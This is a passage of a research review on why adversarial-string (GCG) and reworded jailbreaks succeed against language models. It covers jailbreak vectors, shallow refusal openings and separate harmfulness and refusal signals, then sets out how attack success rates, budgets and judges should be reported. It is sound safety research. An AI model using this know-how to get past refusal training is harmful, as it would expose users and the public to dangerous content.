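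A plain paraphrase, such as "What are the steps for making an origami crane?", can't work in quite this way because it contains no extra text that could draw attention away from the request. A long story around the request might draw attention away from it, but none of the added texts in this study was a story.

### Vectors shared between attacks

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery put GCG and readable jailbreaks through the same test. They used four models, 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. For each effective type, they averaged the difference in activations between requests with and without the jailbreak, and called the result a jailbreak vector.

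They then took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one vector at a time as the model ran. The table shows how many of these attacks still worked, averaged over all the types tested on that model, including GCG:

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request placed among poetry exercises | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
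| Role-play as an amoral chatbot | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

The GCG vector stopped every attack in the test, and vectors from readable jailbreaks stopped nearly all of them. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Vectors even transferred between jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalisation. The fourth model, MPT 7B, gave similar results for readable jailbreaks, but GCG worked too rarely on it to produce a vector.

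Ball and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a component, but that component may only reflect their shared outcome. Each vector represents the difference between a request that the model would refuse and a version that it would answer. One attack could hide the harm and another could outweigh it, and both would leave the model about to comply. Subtracting either vector would then push the model back towards refusal, even though the attacks had worked differently up to that point.

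The readable jailbreaks also cover only a narrow range of rewording. Nearly all the effective ones surround the harmful request with role-play or instructions but don't change its wording. R2D2 resisted templates of this kind much better than the rewritten requests of PAIR and TAP. The shared vectors may therefore reflect a link between GCG and templates that doesn't extend to rewritten requests.

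Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks share the mechanism of making the request look less harmful to the model. Most of them weakened a harmfulness direction, but the size of the drop did not match the success rate. The poetry prompt was one of the two that weakened it most, yet it worked only 30% of the time on Qwen. A role-play prompt that weakened it much less worked 97% of the time.

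### The first words of the answer

Another account places the weakness common to both kinds of attack in the model's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions, and the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

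These openings were nearly enough to make a model safe without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The probabilities that the chat and base models gave to each token of a harmful answer also differed much more in the first few tokens than in later ones. Once a chat model had begun a harmful answer, it often continued it.

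Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because training contains few examples of a model that starts to help and then refuses. People rarely write such answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gives the training little chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

This argument explains GCG well, because GCG optimises a string to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. It could also help explain why rewording works, since a model that has begun to answer a past-tense question would be unlikely to refuse later. But Qi and colleagues apply the argument to forced openings, optimised strings and repeated random sampling, and do not compare strings with reworded requests. The argument also doesn't explain how each attack gets past the opening, so the two attacks could exploit the same weakness by different means.

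GCG's string also does more than supply the opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the model's answer with an agreeable phrase but blocked the string's influence on the markers, most of the attacks still failed.

How far into an answer the protection extends depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with a staged method. The staged method also made the models more resistant to forced openings.

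### Recognising harm and refusing

If a model recognises harm in one step and refuses in another, an attack could interfere with either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of two such steps in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model answered it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-template markers that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

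Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions have different effects by asking the models whether a request could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The models usually answer "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mainly produce words associated with refusal. The test is therefore better evidence that the two directions differ than that one of them represents a decision to decline.

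Zhao and colleagues compared jailbreaks that used added strings, persuasion or prompt templates. The jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. On Qwen2, a detector the researchers built from the harmfulness signal identified 75% of successful persuasion prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8%. Persuasion thus often worked even though the harmfulness signal was still present in the model's activations.

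Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also compared strings with paraphrased prompts, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Yeo and colleagues found separate features for harm and refusal, with the harm features feeding into the refusal features. Weakening the harm features suppressed the refusal features at rates of 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for weakening random features.

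Both kinds of attack suppressed refusal features, which suggests that they share at least the last step. But GCG was ineffective in this experiment, so the strings came from other methods.

Different rewordings can also affect different signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three attacks:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
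|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Like the GCG string that Arditi and colleagues studied, the persona prompt suppresses refusal. PAIR seems to work earlier, by making the request look harmless. But the signal along the refusal direction was still present in successful PAIR attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this direction alone decides whether a model refuses. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, so the comparison with GCG relies on different models and measurements.

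GCG's effect on the harmfulness signal is less clear. Ball and colleagues found that the signal fell, whereas Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which added strings barely changed it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG strings shifted several models' activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. If the strings made the request look innocent, the activations should shift away from these concepts. But the shift may reflect the answer the model is about to write rather than its assessment of the request.

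Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would appear together. On Llama, this reduced PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but the code attack's only from 35% to 29%. The difference fits their explanation, because PAIR leaves one of the two signals for the training to build on and the code attack leaves neither. However, ordinary refusal training on the same examples reduced PAIR's rate to 4.7%, so the drop isn't strong evidence for the explanation. The clearer benefit was less over-refusal, with the model refusing 3.5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training.

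Even when PAIR had suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, the signal returned as the model wrote its answer. In a related experiment, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally begin the model's turn and inserted them partway through a harmful answer. The activations at those markers clearly showed that the text was harmful, and more clearly as the answer grew longer. These findings fit the argument about first tokens, since a model can have the information it needs to stop without having learned to use it partway through an answer.

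### Probes that fail on new attacks

If all jailbreaks left the same trace in a model's activations, a probe trained on some of them should detect the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts, 35 attack methods and five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes used activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. On attack methods included in their training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

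Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different method each time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features.

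Probes might also transfer poorly because they have learned to recognise the attack methods. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe that recognises the method can predict success well on familiar attacks but not on a new one. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model family, warns that linear directions can rely on superficial features of the wording and still score well on familiar data. Kirch and colleagues' steering results partly answer this objection. When they used their non-linear probes to alter activations, compliance changed in the expected direction, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that universal features could still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

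The study also doesn't directly compare GCG with rewording. All 35 methods were designed to work on any model, so none used strings optimised separately for each of the five models. A more direct test would train a probe only on GCG strings and try it on PAIR prompts, then do the reverse.

### What small open models can show

Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they studied the effect of a string in only one model, which had 1.8 billion. Ball and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion, and Yeo and colleagues' had 8 billion. Results like these can prove that a mechanism exists and disprove claims that something holds for all models, but they can't establish how common the mechanism is in the largest commercial systems.

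There is some evidence that the basic structure is similar in larger models. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions separated at about the same relative depth in the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Before the extra training, however, the larger model was more vulnerable to the code attack, which succeeded on 68.8% of requests, compared with 35.0% for the smaller model.

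Commercial systems differ from these models in more than size. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, which gives it more chances to reassess the request, so a signal at the last marker may matter less. A model trained to give safe partial answers may depend less on a fixed refusal opening. Separate classifiers can block an attack even after it has changed the chatbot's activations. Outside researchers usually can't measure any of this without the developer's cooperation.

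## How robustness should be measured

A gap in attack success rate (ASR) between added strings and rewordings may come from the test rather than the model. For example, one attack may have had more attempts or a more lenient judge.

### Separate results for each kind of attack

A report on robustness should give separate success rates for added strings, paraphrases, reframings, and requests that are both reworded and combined with an added string. It should also state the threat model for each one: access to the weights, the system instructions, any filters around the model, and the effort spent on each request.

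The details of an evaluation can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded on 77% of requests with their reference settings, but only 47% when they left out the system instructions. A benchmark's name doesn't identify the attack used. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, takes its 400 requests from Mazeika and colleagues but sends them without any attack and uses a different judge.

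Separate rates are still not enough. Suppose strings succeed on 40% of requests and rewordings also succeed on 40%. The share of requests on which at least one of them works is

combined = strings + rewordings − both

Researchers should record which requests each attack breaks and publish the share broken by at least one of them, because an attacker can try both. This combined rate can't be calculated from the two separate success rates alone. If a gradient-based attack and a rephrasing attack each break 40% of requests, the combined rate is 40% if they break the same requests, 64% if their successes are independent, and 80% if they never break the same request.

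An average across attacks can hide large changes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. They gave each attack up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests. The last row is a new calculation from their results:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
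| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Handwritten templates and encodings | 86% | 83% |
| Average | 73% | 75% |

The average attack success rate hardly changed, although PAIR became less successful and GCG nearly twice as successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training prompts looked nothing like GCG's strings. GCG ran for only ten steps, which is a very short search, so its 36% success rate doesn't measure how many requests a longer search would break.

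### Matching the number of attempts

If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same attack on the same model could therefore have an attack success rate of 10% in a paper that allows one attempt and 88% in a paper that allows 20.

That conversion assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 20. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) covers the cases in between by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution that is fitted using a few attempts per request. For a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which also averages 10%, the rate after 20 attempts would be 1 − 9/(9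 + 20), or 69%. Since a single-attempt rate of 10% could mean anywhere from 10% to 88% after 20 attempts, researchers should measure the repeated rate rather than calculate it.

Published comparisons have mixed success rates from a single attempt with success rates from many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG had an attack success rate of 31% and a rival attack had 89%. The rival tried 49 sampling settings and drew eight responses from each, so it had 392 chances per request, while GCG had one. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 attempts.

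Repeating the plain request can also work well. The same researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that makes responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Some of the requests were not really harmful, but many elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on the same model. A report on repeated attacks should therefore include results for the plain request, repeated the same number of times.

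Human testing raises the same problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a recent public contest. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once. These rates describe a typical message and a typical participant, but not a skilled attacker with plenty of time.

### Matching computing power

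Attempts are an awkward unit for GCG, which may test 256,000 strings before it asks for a single full answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs, and include the work of any attacker model and judge. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about

C = 2NL

operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many.

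Suppose the target, the attacker model and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. One pass over a 100-token prompt takes 1.6 trillion operations (1.6 TFLOPs), so a GCG step with 512 candidates takes about 820 TFLOPs, and a full run of 500 steps takes about 410,000 TFLOPs. If the three models process a total of 3,000 tokens for each rewording attempt, one attempt takes 48 TFLOPs and 20 attempts take 960 TFLOPs.

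Twenty rewordings take little more computing power than one GCG step. If GCG were limited to that amount, it would barely start its search. If each attack could instead get full answers to 20 prompts, GCG would use more than 400 times as much computing power as rewording. Since neither comparison is fair on its own, researchers should report each attack's success rate at several budgets and say whether it was still rising at the largest budget.

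Results measured in computation need careful interpretation. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They found that reaching a 50% success rate on the larger model took 20 times as much computation with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with handwritten templates and 2.5 times as much with PAIR. They conclude that size protects mainly against gradient-based attacks.

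Much of that contrast comes from how compute is counted. Nearly all of GCG's compute goes to running the target, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute when the target is 15 times larger. The other two attacks also use a judge, and PAIR uses an attacker model. These models stayed the same size throughout, so the total compute per step grew by a smaller factor. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on how compute is counted, and they show a smaller difference. GCG fell from 99% to 73%, templates from 99% to 94%, and PAIR from 99% to 97%.

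Counting operations also leaves out human effort. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would seem to take no computation, although somebody had to write them. Measuring cost in money can include more of this effort. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

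Another approach is to reduce an attack's score when it needs many steps. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that each extra call to a protected system gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. They score each request as

Z = max(0, S − 0.2(K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of extra steps and N is the maximum. A success on the first attempt scores 1, and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8.

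On Zephyr 7B, the penalty lowered GCG's score from 53% to 45% and PAIR's from 60% to 48%, while a persuasion attack with a single attempt stayed at 61%. PAIR's score fell by exactly a fifth on all three models in the study, so every success received the largest possible penalty, and the scores don't show how quickly PAIR succeeded. The argument about detection also doesn't apply to white-box GCG, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can search in private. Researchers could report the number of prompts a defender would see separately from the total computation.

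### Errors in judging

A judge can create a difference between two attacks even if it is equally accurate on both. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. The expected ASR is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two systems, and the same arithmetic applies to two attacks. Suppose both attacks truly succeed half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses to each. If the judge counts 90% of successful rewordings and 30% of failed ones as successes, the measured attack success rate for rewordings will be 60%. If it counts 76% of successful added strings and 16% of failed ones as successes, the measured rate for added strings will be 46%, a 14-point gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

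False alarms matter more when each request is tested repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 safe responses about 64% of the time. A model that never gave a harmful answer could then appear to fail on most requests.

How much real judges disagree depends on the attack. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than 5 million responses, produced by ten attacks on 25 models. For some attacks, the success rates calculated from the two judges' verdicts differed by as much as 25 percentage points. Style may be one cause, and rewording is likely to change the style of a response. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 points.

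*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that samples many slightly altered prompts from first place to last. But people labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the correction can remove false successes without adding missed ones. If a judge tends to miss harmful details inside stories, the corrected figures will still understate how often reframing succeeds.

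Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which the judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong, so a panel like Franco's still needs checking. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, and that panels of judges reduced such effects but did not remove them.

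Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of perhaps 100 responses for each new attack or defence. That is enough to find a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If the judge is wrong on 10 of the 100, its true error rate could be between about 5% and 18%.

### Other false differences

The position of the added string also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised GCG strings for either the beginning or the end of the prompt, using 100 requests and five models with about 7 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5, the strings succeeded 60% of the time at the beginning and 45% at the end. On Mistral, the rates were 71% and 94%. A test that tries only one position can therefore make a model look more resistant than it is.

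Eddoubi and colleagues then moved each finished string to the other end of the prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked in either position. For strings optimised at the beginning, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, though some of the rise might have come simply from having a second attempt. The effect was larger for strings transferred between models. Strings optimised at the end of prompts to Llama 2 succeeded on Vicuna 24% of the time in their original position and 73% when either position counted.

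The string's position may also affect how the attack works. When successful strings came before the harmful request in Llama 2 prompts, most layers still attended more to the request than to the string. This differs from the attention effect Ben-Tov and colleagues found with strings at the end.

Small programming errors can make GCG look weaker than it is. Llama 2 begins each answer with an invisible spacing token. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the opening GCG was trying to produce, the attack success rate after 250 steps was 63%, compared with 91% when they included it. Similar mistakes are unlikely to affect a person rewriting a request.

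Training can weaken the usual GCG test without making the model safe. Beyer and colleagues found that models with several defences, including circuit breakers and continuous adversarial training, assigned a very low probability to GCG's usual opening, "Sure, here is", even for a harmless request to write a blog post. These models may have learned to avoid the phrase. A fair test would target an opening that the tested model normally uses when it complies.

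A fixed list of rewordings is a weak test of robustness because a developer can train a model to refuse every prompt on it. Testers can avoid this by making new rewordings for each model, or by keeping test sets private and replacing them regularly. Researchers also need to check that each rewording still asks for the forbidden material. They can have people compare it with the original, then try it on a model with no safety training, as Sharma and colleagues did with contest prompts.

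Small test sets also add random error to measured success rates. With 150 requests and a 50% success rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. With 40 requests, the number used in many of the training experiments, it runs from about 34% to 66%.

Finally, each report needs results on harmless requests that sound dangerous, to show whether a model refuses too much. XSTest, a common choice, has become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated. Beyer and colleagues suggest extending it or using larger sets. These tests take little compute compared with GCG because a single response is enough to show whether a model answers a harmless request.

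### What current tests cover

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, one of the newest public measures, on 1 December. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Four of its five parts are public evaluations. The fifth tests whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques", which could mean adversarial strings, rewordings or both.

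Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open models itself, without safety filters. This setup reflects what a real attacker would face, but it means the index compares whole systems with models on their own. Its testers could run GCG directly only on the open models.

Gray Swan's tracker is closer to a test of rewording. It reports the chance that a single- or multi-turn jailbreak succeeds within one attempt, and the overview mentions no gradient-based attacks. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be 51% and 95%, respectively. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

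MLCommons, an industry group, runs the AILuminate benchmark, whose first version graded models' responses to hazardous prompts. In 2025 the group added a draft jailbreak test that measures how far a model's safety score falls under attack. This measure is useful, but readers need separate results for strings produced by gradient-based attacks and for rephrased prompts.

Developers' reports from 2025 also varied in how they tested robustness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described tests that inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported how often prompt injection succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts, which shows the effect of repeated attempts. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 described prompt injection tests using TAP and a search over random tokens, neither of which needs gradients. Developers, unlike outsiders, could also run GCG directly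 on their own models.

Many developers also use outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine organisations, including Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, that tested one developer's models. The longest continuous access any of them had before release was between two and three weeks. The list gives the subjects of the tests, such as biological jailbreaks, but not success rates by type of attack.

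Regulation leaves most of these choices to developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, and its 2025 code of practice calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking. Neither requires GCG or any other particular attack, so two developers could comply by running very different tests. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 commercial models, recommends publishing attack success rates by type of strategy with every release.

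### One score or several

A single score makes models easier to compare, since someone choosing among the 56 models in the Artificial Analysis index can't study a dozen success rates for each. A fixed score also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the test on which its model did best.

Models that behave differently can earn the same combined score. If an index gave refusals twice the weight of harmless answers, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 90. So would a model that refuses every harmful request and answers only 70% of harmless ones. Averaging over attacks has the same problem, as the results for Qwen3-4B show.

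If a report needs one headline number, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds is better than an average across attacks, because attackers can choose whichever method works. This share can only rise as testers add attacks or attempts, so two such shares are comparable only if they come from the same attacks and budgets. Readers also need the results for each attack to know what to fix.

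### An example report

The table below describes two invented models, each with 8 billion parameters. Testers used the same 400 harmful requests for both, checked samples of responses by hand and corrected for the judge's errors. For each request, each attack could submit up to 20 prompts for the model to answer in full. The brackets show approximate 95% confidence intervals, which account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests.

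| Test | Access and computation per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one attempt | Black-box; 32 TFLOPs | 2% (1–4) | 2% (1–4) |
| Plain request, 20 attempts | Black-box; 640 TFLOPs | 6% (4–9) | 5% (3–8) |
| GCG strings at either end | White-box; 410,000 TFLOPs | 40% (35–45) | 8% (6–11) |
| Paraphrase | Black-box; 960 TFLOPs | 12% (9–16) | 20% (16–24) |
| Reframing | Black-box; 960 TFLOPs | 36% (31–41) | 50% (45–55) |
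| Reframing with a GCG string | White-box; 411,000 TFLOPs | 44% (39–49) | 54% (49–59) |
| At least one attack succeeded | All of the above | 49% (44–54) | 60% (55–65) |
| Harmless requests answered (400 requests) | One attempt | 82% (78–85) | 94% (91–96) |

The four attack rows average 33% for both models, but the models have different weaknesses. If the developers plan to publish the weights, Model A's 40% under GCG is a serious concern. If they offer the models only through a website, rewording is the easier attack, and Model B is weaker against it. Model A has the lower combined rate, but it refuses three times as many harmless requests, so some of its apparent resistance may be a general tendency to refuse.
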